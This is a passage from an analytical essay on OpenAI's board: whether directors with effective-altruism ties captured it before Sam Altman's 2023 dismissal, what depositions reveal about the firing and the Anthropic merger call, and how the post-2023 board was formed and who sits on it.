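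Most likely, Karnofsky recommended Toner and the rest of the board approved her. That would support the accusation of capture for one of the two directors with EA ties in 2023. How the other, McCauley, got her seat is still unknown. Karnofsky was a director when she joined and may have suggested her, but Loeber found no record of who did.

### Ties and beliefs

Much of the argument about Toner and McCauley treats a connection with an EA organisation as evidence of what they believed in 2023.

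Toner had many connections to effective altruism. She encountered the movement as a student in Melbourne and became active in it. After graduating in 2014, she worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and at Open Philanthropy. In 2019 she joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had started with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. She also sat on GovAI's advisory board.

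She told the Wall Street Journal that both she and the movement had changed a lot since 2014, and the Journal reported that she had been distancing herself from it in recent years. She said this after the movement had become an embarrassment, so sceptics can discount it. But the older connections are weak evidence of her views in 2023, because many people no longer hold the beliefs of a movement they joined at 22.

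McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had fewer connections to effective altruism, but one was stronger. In November 2023 she was on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that housed several of the movement's central organisations. Trustees share legal responsibility for what their charity does, so this was a much closer tie than having once worked for a grantmaker. Critics nevertheless concentrated on Toner, perhaps because she had recently published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

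These facts don't show how either woman would vote on a particular question, since effective altruists disagree about AI. People outside the movement can also favour caution about AI. A reader of Loeber's timeline asked who decides that an organisation such as GovAI is "highly ideological". Loeber offered little support for the phrase beyond GovAI's funding source and the names of its advisers.

The ties between Toner and McCauley were modest. They knew each other, moved in the same circles and advised the same research organisation, so they probably trusted each other, but neither depended on the other for a living. While Karnofsky was on the board, he led the grantmaker that had funded Toner's employer, which might have made her reluctant to oppose him, but they overlapped for a few weeks at most. After he left, no other OpenAI director is known to have controlled her salary or her employer's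 funding.

Other directors had closer ties. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had founded OpenAI together and worked there every day, and Altman was the other two's boss. Zilis had children with Musk. According to Piedmont Exedra, after Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI's founders "to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She later joined the board at Altman's invitation. If sitting on GovAI's advisory board threatened directors' independence, Zilis's ties to Musk were a much greater threat to hers.

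### Sutskever and D'Angelo

Toner and McCauley could not dismiss Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo, and few people considered either man an effective altruist.

Roberts conceded that Sutskever's position was unclear. As evidence of something "cult-like", he repeated The Atlantic's report that Sutskever had led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a party in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Sutskever had also commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that does not meet human objectives, and set fire to it. These stories suggest that he thought with unusual intensity about powerful AI and how it could go wrong, but they do not connect him to effective altruism.

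D'Angelo's supposed conflict was commercial. Loeber thought he should have resigned when he began building Poe, a chatbot platform that partly used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it. D'Angelo had also been chief technology officer of Facebook, which Dustin Moskovitz co-founded before he helped to start Open Philanthropy, but a shared former employer is a very weak tie.

D'Angelo also seems to have been more than a follower. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever recalled discussing his concerns with the board's "independent" members (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley). He said that either D'Angelo or all three had asked him to collect screenshots to support his claims. If these three directors were a faction, their common trait was that none of them worked for OpenAI.

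A faction does not need a majority of believers if it can win over enough other people, and small determined groups often lead larger ones. But persuading colleagues is an ordinary part of a director's job. The charge of capture holds only if Sutskever and D'Angelo followed the other two for reasons other than their own judgment of Altman, and the lists of jobs and grants give no sign that they did.

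*New Things Have Come To Light*, a commentary on the crisis, argues that Altman's side made effective altruism a scapegoat to draw attention away from his own conduct and make it easier to remake the board. That could explain why the accusation spread so quickly. But the accusation could still be true even if it was convenient for Altman, and people such as Armstrong may have just been reacting to the first facts they heard.

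### Why the share rose

After Karnofsky left in autumn 2021, two of the board's nine directors had EA ties. That number stayed at two, but their share rose from 22% to 33% because three other directors left and nobody replaced them, which reduced the board to six.

The EA-tied directors do not appear to have caused any of those departures. Hoffman, who had been an important supporter of the plan to create OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, stepped down in January 2023, citing potential conflicts with his investments. One of Loeber's readers pointed to reporting by the news site Semafor that Altman had forced Hoffman out. If that is correct, Altman himself began the changes that left the board less friendly to him.

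Loeber did not know why Zilis had left in March, and other commentators guessed it was because she had children with Musk. Zilis was sorry to leave, but in a text that became public in the trial, she told a friend that there was "nothing to be done" when the father of her children was starting a competitor and would recruit from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

Hurd left in July to run for president. American charities may not support candidates for office, so staying on a charity's board while he ran would have been awkward at least. Loeber found it puzzling that Hurd gave up his campaign three months later, but campaigns often fail that quickly.

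According to press reports in November 2023, the seats stayed empty because the remaining directors could not agree on new members. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the departures had tipped the board towards academics and outsiders who were less loyal to Altman. That description is more accurate than calling the change a takeover by effective altruists, because the board mainly lost people who might have sided with Altman.

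### How many votes two directors had

Two directors who vote together need three of the other seven votes to pass a motion on a board of nine, and two of the other four on a board of six. To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that the two always agree, that every other director is equally likely to vote yes or no, and that a tied motion fails. The pair's vote then decides the result whenever the motion would pass with their support and fail without it.

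On the board of nine, the pair's votes decide the result when three or four of the other seven members vote yes, which happens in 70 of the 128 possible combinations, or about 55%. On the board of six, they decide it when two or three of the other four vote yes, which happens in 10 of 16 combinations, or about 63%. The departures increased the pair's influence modestly. By the same method, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever voting together on the board of six would have decided the result in 7 of 8 combinations, or about 88%.

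Directors do not vote at random, and Altman and the two other executives on the board turned out not to act as a bloc. But anyone who infers control from the number of like-minded directors should have worried more about the executives than about the effective altruists.

Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been on the board. If two or three of them had stayed, the four votes against Altman would have been one short of a majority. If only one had stayed, the four would still have been a majority of the seven members, but that director could have argued the others out of it or warned Altman.

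Toner and McCauley held their largest share of the board just after the vote, when Altman and Brockman were off it and the two women were half of the four remaining directors. Together they could block any decision but could not pass one without another director's vote. This lasted only days, until Altman returned.

### Nominations and ties as evidence of capture

Seven people joined the board between 2018 and 2021, but good evidence of who proposed them exists for only two. Altman invited Zilis, and Karnofsky probably recommended Toner. Two of the seven, McCauley and Toner, had known EA ties. A faction that controlled appointments would normally have added more than two members in four years, especially as one of the two replaced its original member.

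The vacancies of 2023 are harder to interpret. A group that controlled appointments could have filled the three empty seats with its own people, and the EA-tied directors did not. But blocking appointments would also have preserved their influence, since two directors count for more on a board of six than on a board of nine. It would help to know who proposed and who rejected each candidate that year. The charge of faction would be much stronger if Toner and McCauley had turned down well-qualified people for not being effective altruists. If they had instead objected to candidates as too close to Altman, they would have been doing what independent directors are supposed to do.

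Some directors did have ties to effective altruism, and OpenAI's executives had some reason to worry about how those ties looked. One donor's money and staff helped bring two people onto the board in succession, and a third director had a leading role in the movement. All three probably shared a serious concern about AI catastrophe, as did OpenAI's founders when they accepted the grant. But members of a faction also act together regularly, and the best evidence of that concerns a group that included D'Angelo. Even if Toner and McCauley were a faction, they could not control the six-member board unless other directors chose to vote with them.

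## What the dismissal of Sam Altman shows about the board's motives

Judging the chief executive is one of a board's main duties. The vote by Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo to dismiss Altman therefore shows capture only if they put a cause ahead of OpenAI's mission.

At the time, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Musk's lawsuit has since produced sworn accounts from Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

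### The empty seats

After Will Hurd left in July 2023, the board had six members. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo). For months, the six could not agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

Heath (2026) published excerpts from the directors' depositions in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The board considered four AI safety researchers as possible members: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed that Altman had dragged his feet in these discussions, and said he contributed to a deadlock over adding a safety expert. She recalled that he generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds.

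The list of researchers gives some support to the accusation of factionalism, because Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and Christiano had advised it. A group that wanted to keep seats for effective altruists might have drawn up a similar list, but so might anyone looking for prominent AI safety researchers in 2023, since Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field. Heath does not report who proposed each of the four.

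One of Altman's candidates was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. McCauley testified that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor, and she thought Taylor had mentioned knowing Altman for a very long time. She doubted that he could make decisions about Altman impartially. Independent directors ought to object when a candidate is too close to the chief executive, and her objection had nothing to do with effective altruism.

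The even split made agreement harder, because a seventh director could have given either side a majority.

Toner also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's presidential campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board later. As far as she could recall, the money was to come from Altman personally, so on his return Hurd would have been supervising one of his own large donors. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate.

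### Altman's attempts to remove D'Angelo and Toner

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably leave because the conflict of interest over his chatbot platform, Poe, had grown too large. Toner says this surprised her because the directors had already agreed that the test for an unacceptable conflict was close involvement with a company that trained its own frontier models, and Poe did not train any. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director.

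The matter faded after Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to oversee the company more actively. But Loeber, who had no part in the dispute, also objected to Poe, so Altman's complaint was not absurd.

In October 2023 Altman objected to Toner's newly published paper, which compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. He again had grounds for complaint, since companies don't expect their directors to praise a competitor in print. Even Sutskever, who by then wanted Altman gone, testified that he found publishing it "a strange thing for her to do" and close to obviously inappropriate. Sutskever discussed removing her with Altman and at one point supported it.

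Toner objected mainly to Altman's methods. She claimed that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Supporting this, McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's own view by saying she thought Toner should obviously leave.

That alleged lie would have helped Altman get Toner off the board. If removing a director took a simple majority of the six directors, he needed four votes, and the employees on the board had only three. He therefore had to win over D'Angelo or McCauley, or convince Toner that she had lost so much support that she should resign.

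The table shows what her departure would have changed, assuming that the other directors voted along the lines they did in November.

| Directors on the board | Sutskever sides with Altman and Brockman | Sutskever sides with the independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 3 to 3, so neither side can fill a seat | 4 to 2 against Altman |
| Five, without Toner | 3 to 2 for Altman | 3 to 2 against Altman |

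The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted on the day after the board agreed to reinstate Altman, thought this explained the whole dispute. In Gwern's account, removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint a director who agreed with him, then another, until the majority was permanent. Gwern argued that everyone on the board could work this out, which was why they had been unable to agree on new members.

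Removing Toner would have given Altman control of the board only if Sutskever stayed loyal to him. Sutskever had in fact turned against Altman, so he, D'Angelo and McCauley could still have dismissed Altman by 3 to 2 without Toner. Altman probably didn't know that, because Sutskever was hiding his plans from him. As far as Altman knew, removing one independent director would have turned a tie into control of the board. Removing D'Angelo in April would have had the same effect once Hurd left.

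Toner had a personal stake in the vote because Altman was trying to remove her from the board. She has said that the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when he began that effort. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* dates the first discussions to late October, the same month as the paper, so the two efforts at least overlapped.

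### Why Sutskever waited

In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed a newspaper's claim that he had been waiting for a moment when the board might agree to replace Altman. When a lawyer asked what he had been waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam."

Ilya Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until after what he called "a sequence of rapid departures".

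OpenAI's chief scientist, himself a director, believed for at least a year that Altman should go, but saw no point in proposing it because too many directors were Altman's friends. This is probably the best evidence that somebody plotted against Altman, and it also counts against the view that the earlier board was doing its job. The timing doesn't settle his motive, because a schemer and an employee with a serious complaint about his boss might both wait for a less friendly board.

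### The memo and the complaints about honesty

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. After talking to the other independent directors, who wanted screenshots as evidence, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told a lawyer that he had thought termination was the appropriate action.

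Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was in a good position to know, but Sutskever checked very little of what she gave him. He didn't speak to several people whose experiences he described, and when a lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In one passage he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed a safety review. He later realised he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

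Murati has repeated some of her complaints under oath. She testified that Altman undermined her and pitted executives against each other (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She also said he did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet she wanted him back in November 2023, because she thought OpenAI was close to falling apart and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Because she opposed the dismissal, she had less reason to exaggerate Altman's faults than the directors who had to defend it, so she is a more convincing witness than they are.

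At the trial, Toner said that there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley's deposition is more specific. A lawyer read out six incidents, and she agreed that each had played a part:

- Altman's delays over adding a safety expert to the board
- his statement that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
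- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without that safety board's review
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his false account of her opinion about Toner
- his claim that OpenAI's lawyers had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review

The directors had also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, which invested in other companies. D'Angelo learned of possible problems with the fund from other guests at a dinner and emailed the board with questions. Toner said this troubled them because Altman supposedly sat on the board as an independent director, by which OpenAI meant that he had no financial interest in the company. (He would not count as independent in the usual sense, since he ran it.)

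Altman denies that he was dishonest. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that when he testified, he rejected the other witnesses' description of him. The verdict did not settle whether to believe him or them.

A director from outside the group shared one of these complaints. Shivon Zilis, who had joined the board at Altman's invitation, testified that she and "the entire board" had been extremely concerned that they were given no warning of ChatGPT's release. Her ties to Musk give her a reason to criticise Altman now, but she sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, and nobody has accused her of being an effective altruist.

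### Whether the board acted over safety

Three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews, so safety was clearly a factor in the decision. But a director can object to being misled about a safety review without thinking the product was dangerous.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert on nonprofits, made a similar point. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said a board could not accept it if a chief executive released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove this had happened. His principle is sound even if they could not, because directors depend on what the chief executive tells them and cannot oversee a company if they have to check every statement.

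Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive two days after the dismissal. He wrote on X that he had asked about the board's reasons before accepting the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. His account was secondhand, but he had publicly argued for slower AI development, so directors who had acted to slow OpenAI down would have had little reason to hide that from him.

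In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct a much longer inquiry, in which its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the directors had acted because of a "loss of trust" in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

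WilmerHale also found that the board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust even when it doesn't have to. The lawyers were more critical of the process, finding that the directors had rushed and had acted without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

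OpenAI has not published the full findings, and the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust (Fortune, 2024). At the trial in May 2026, Zilis complained that the public still had not learned what really happened.

The directors who released the summary had just expressed full confidence in Altman, so they had a reason to play down anything that embarrassed him. That makes the finding that supports the old board's honesty more believable. The finding about safety was more convenient for them, because customers and investors would have worried if the old board had thought OpenAI's products were dangerous. But it matches what Shear wrote and what Toner has said since, and the directors, Shear and Toner had different interests.

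### The call with Anthropic

The best evidence that ideology motivated the board comes from the weekend after the vote. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

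Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea of a merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, although he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it.

Toner disputes this. In a public reply quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen". She also disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger, but didn't say what she thought of the idea herself. Her statement about the call does little to contradict his testimony, because he had said he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute went further than his testimony when it reported that he had identified her as suggesting the merger.

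Neither of them denies that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival. The discussion took place within about two days of Altman's dismissal, and it looks very bad to anyone who already suspected a takeover by effective altruists. Toner had recently praised Anthropic, and its president was married to Karnofsky, the former director who had probably recommended Toner for her seat.

There are more ordinary explanations. The board needed a permanent chief executive, OpenAI's staff and investors were in revolt, and Dario Amodei had once led research there. The board could also have defended a merger under OpenAI's charter, in which the organisation promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Anthropic was not ahead of OpenAI in 2023, so the promise did not strictly apply,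 but it shows that OpenAI's founders did not think the company had to stay independent in all circumstances.

Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever recalled her putting it even more directly. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that point.

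Toner's remark was a reasonable description of her legal position, though it sounds fanatical to an investor. She was a director of a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity, and a charity can sometimes serve its purpose best by closing one of its businesses. It is less clear that this was true in November 2023, because most of the staff were ready to leave for Microsoft and would have taken their knowledge to a company that no such charity controlled.

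### A quarrel between colleagues

Some people at the time thought the dismissal had little to do with duty or ideology. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of a message that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to colleagues two days after the dismissal. Scott thought Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". *Why Sam Altman was fired*, a news article about the same email, describes bruised egos and a fight over computing resources.

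The memo gives this some support. One of its complaints was that Altman had set another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, against Sutskever. Sutskever said in his deposition that Altman had told the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. Most people in his position would have resented that, and resentment may have made him too quick to believe Murati's stories.

However, Heath reported that Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares when he voted, and moving against Altman put their value at risk. A private grudge also does not explain why D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley agreed with him.

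Within days Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. This does not mean he had decided the memo was wrong, and in 2026 he confirmed to the jury that he had written it.

### How well each explanation fits

Ordinary oversight explains nearly everything that happened before the vote. The directors heard serious complaints from two of the company's most senior people, asked for evidence, compared it with their own experience of Altman, and stopped trusting him. They investigated badly, but inexperienced directors who feared that Altman would outmanoeuvre them could easily have made the same mistakes without sharing an ideology.

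Ideology explains much less of this period. It does not explain D'Angelo's vote or Murati's decision to hand over screenshots. D'Angelo is the most important case because he was neither an effective altruist nor one of Altman's subordinates. He was hardly neutral, since Poe gave him a commercial interest in OpenAI's affairs and Altman had tried to remove him. But he did not treat the dismissal as a cause to fight for. He kept his seat when Altman returned, and by March 2024 he was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman's leadership.

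Toner's and McCauley's beliefs about AI probably did affect how much weight they gave to some of the complaints. Directors who see AI as an ordinary product might have forgiven a misleading answer about a safety review, and would have seen less need for a safety expert on the board. Those beliefs may also explain why the board held out for several days as the company fell apart, and why some directors could consider a merger with Anthropic. This is evidence that a shared outlook influenced the directors, but capture would mean that they put their group's aims above OpenAI's mission, and on safety their outlook largely matched that mission.

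The merger talks with Anthropic remain the hardest fact to explain as ordinary oversight. If messages showed that Toner or McCauley had discussed a merger with Anthropic before 17 November, the dismissal would look much more like a faction's plan. But Sutskever, who opposed the merger and had no reason to protect its supporters, remembered the proposal coming after Altman was dismissed.

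## The case that management's allies have controlled OpenAI's board since 2023

Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and Altman helped choose the directors who would supervise him. Critics have complained ever since that the board serves OpenAI's management and investors.

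Musk made the boldest version of this complaint. According to California Insider, he alleged that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, helped to engineer a "coup" after the dismissal and seize the board. The jury never decided whether this was true. But the trial made public the messages in which Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors, so the formation of this board is now better documented than most of the appointments before 2023.

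### The messages of 21 November 2023

Only the remaining directors had the legal authority to elect new ones. In practice they could hardly refuse to do so, because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered them jobs. Two days after Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted the existing directors to go, and that they had agreed in principle to step down but were delaying while they vetted possible successors. Fortune also reported that investors including Microsoft and Thrive Capital were reviewing candidates, among them Bret Taylor.

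On 21 November Altman texted Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott to ask for Microsoft's views on candidates. The first public copy of the thread had the names blacked out. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported the names when a fuller copy emerged during Nadella's testimony in May 2026.

| Suggested by | Candidate | Response in the thread |
|---|---|---|
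| Nadella | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | None reported |
| Smith | Anne Sweeney, former president of Disney-ABC Television; Leslie Kilgore, former marketing chief of Netflix | Scott called Kilgore "very reasonable" |
| Scott | Amy Rao of Human Rights Watch; Emilie Choi of Coinbase; Julia Hartz, co-founder of Eventbrite; Ciporra Herman, formerly of Facebook; Maynard Webb, former head of LiveOps; Jeff Weiner, former head of LinkedIn | None reported |
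| Scott | Bing Gordon, a video game executive and former Amazon director | Nadella objected |
| Scott, as a joke | Himself | Nadella disliked the idea |
| Unclear | Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great", and Nadella liked the message |
| Unclear | Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | "Strong, strong no" from Scott |

Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. That is an ordinary concern for an investor, but a charity has no duty to protect an investor from competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up".

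By evening Altman had proposed a three-member board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers was smart but "so mercurial" that choosing him was too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement, given his conversations with Summers and the situation. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

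OpenAI then announced exactly this board, with Taylor as chair. Taylor was one of Altman's earlier candidates, and McCauley had considered him too close to Altman.

### Arrivals and departures

When he took over as chair, Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilising the company, recruiting a "qualified and diverse board" and improving its procedures. He intended to step away once this was done. Almost three years later, he still chaired the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company.

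The table begins with the November 2023 deal. Its last column applies only from October 2025, when the restructuring gave the for-profit company its current board.

| Date | Change | Directors of the nonprofit | Of these, also voting on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley leave; Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo | 3 | – |
| March 2024 | Altman returns; Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join | 7 | – |
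| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | 8 | – |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | 9 | – |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | 10 | – |
| 2025 | Simo leaves to become an OpenAI executive | 9 | – |
| October 2025 | The restructuring takes effect | 9 | 8 |
| November 2025 | Summers resigns after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | 8 | 7 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | 10 | 9 |
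| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | 11 | 9 |

Seven of the eleven directors in September 2026 had made their careers mainly in business: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. Seligman is a former president of Sony's American arm. Ogunlesi runs the investment fund Global Infrastructure Partners and is a senior managing director at BlackRock, according to The Verge's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*. Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the American bank BNY.

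The other four had more varied backgrounds. Desmond-Hellmann ran the Gates Foundation. Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency until early 2024, as Peters reported in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*. Kolter and Christiano are AI safety researchers.

### Why critics see capture

After losing his job as chief executive, Altman proposed three people to oversee him and got all three. Those three and the people they appointed then filled every later vacancy. D'Angelo is the only director besides Altman who served before the crisis, so nine of the ten people who supervise Altman owe their seats to a board whose first members he proposed. All nine are also what researchers on boards call co-opted directors, meaning that they joined after the current chief executive took office.

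The newcomers also roughly fit Toner's account of the candidates Altman used to propose. Not all founded start-ups, but six of the eleven who have joined since the dismissal came from business. Only two were AI safety researchers, and the second did not join until September 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027. Bankers can help with that, so a chief executive who wants a successful sale would welcome them.

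Critics can also point to Simo's career. She ran the grocery delivery company Instacart when she became a director in 2024, and by 2025 she had agreed to run OpenAI's applications business under Altman. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that she gave up the post in July 2026 because of illness. A director who might want a job from the chief executive has a reason not to annoy him, and the usual tests of independence ignore jobs that a director has not yet taken. Nobody has shown that Simo was lenient with Altman while she was overseeing him.

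### Directors who sit on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation has mostly filled the for-profit company's board with its own directors. When the restructuring took effect in October 2025, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also joined the company's board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the purpose was to advance the mission and commercial success together and avoid "fragmented governance".

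There is a good argument for the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. The directors of 2023 complained that they had received no warning of ChatGPT's release, and people who attend the company's board meetings are more likely to hear about such things in time. A separate foundation board would depend on what the company chose to tell it.

Directors who sit on both boards have to judge their own work. Suppose the company's board approves a profitable product that the foundation ought to oppose. The foundation can replace the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Those nine also owe duties to both organisations, and these duties can conflict.

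Some of these directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The campaign fought the restructuring and has an interest in finding conflicts, and no court filing or independent news report cited here confirms how much either bank pays. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the two appointments, it described both men's careers at length but did not mention that their companies were customers.

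A director can count as independent even if their employer is a customer of the company. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, disqualifies a director whose employer pays the listed company more than $1 million a year or 2% of the employer's own revenue, whichever is greater. Under that rule, the chief executive of a bank with $15 billion in revenue could count as an independent director of OpenAI even if the bank paid OpenAI $300 million a year. The rule does not bind OpenAI, which is not listed there, but it shows how large a commercial tie the usual standards allow.

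Such a tie could also push a director in either direction. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models wants them to be available and cheap, which could make its chief executive impatient with delays. But the bank would also suffer badly if those models leaked its data or attacked its systems, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs.

D'Angelo's tie, through his company's chatbot platform Poe, is older and better documented, and Altman once called it a conflict. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, a market that OpenAI's products affect. Ogunlesi's fund invests in infrastructure and could benefit from the growth of AI without receiving any money from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain concludes that most of the directors are entangled with OpenAI's business, but it reaches a majority only by counting interests in the wider industry. Those interests could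 bias a director towards faster growth but would not make the director loyal to Altman.

### What Altman and Microsoft did not get

If Microsoft tried to choose the board, it mostly failed. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Microsoft put forward 14 names and that only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined, several months later. GeekWire's account of the thread also includes 14 names, counting Scott's joking mention of himself and the two people Nadella opposed. If these are the same 14, Microsoft's executives seriously favoured at most eleven people, one of whom got a seat. Desmond-Hellmann had run one of the world's largest foundations, so a charity could easily have thought of her without Nadella's help.

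Microsoft's objections had mixed results. Greene and Gordon stayed off the board, though nobody knows whether they would have joined otherwise. Summers got a seat despite Smith's doubts. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally it could have, but the directors would have found it hard to ignore their biggest investor while it was offering jobs to their staff. Microsoft also received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

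Altman had to compromise too, because he could not return without the consent of the directors who had dismissed him. He lost his board seat for about four months, and Brockman lost his and has not regained it. D'Angelo stayed, although he had voted for the dismissal and Altman had tried to remove him in April. The new board also commissioned an outside inquiry into Altman's conduct. Altman was presumably unhappy about some of this when he called the arrangement "bullshit", though it is unclear from the messages which part he meant.

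The deal also reduced management's formal power. Before the dismissal, three of OpenAI's six directors worked for the company, but in September 2026 Altman was the only employee among eleven. OpenAI counts the other directors listed in *Our structure* as independent, and most of them probably are by the usual definition.

### The 2025 memorandum

To complete its restructuring, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. In October 2025 it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which contains several conditions meant to keep the foundation in control of the company.

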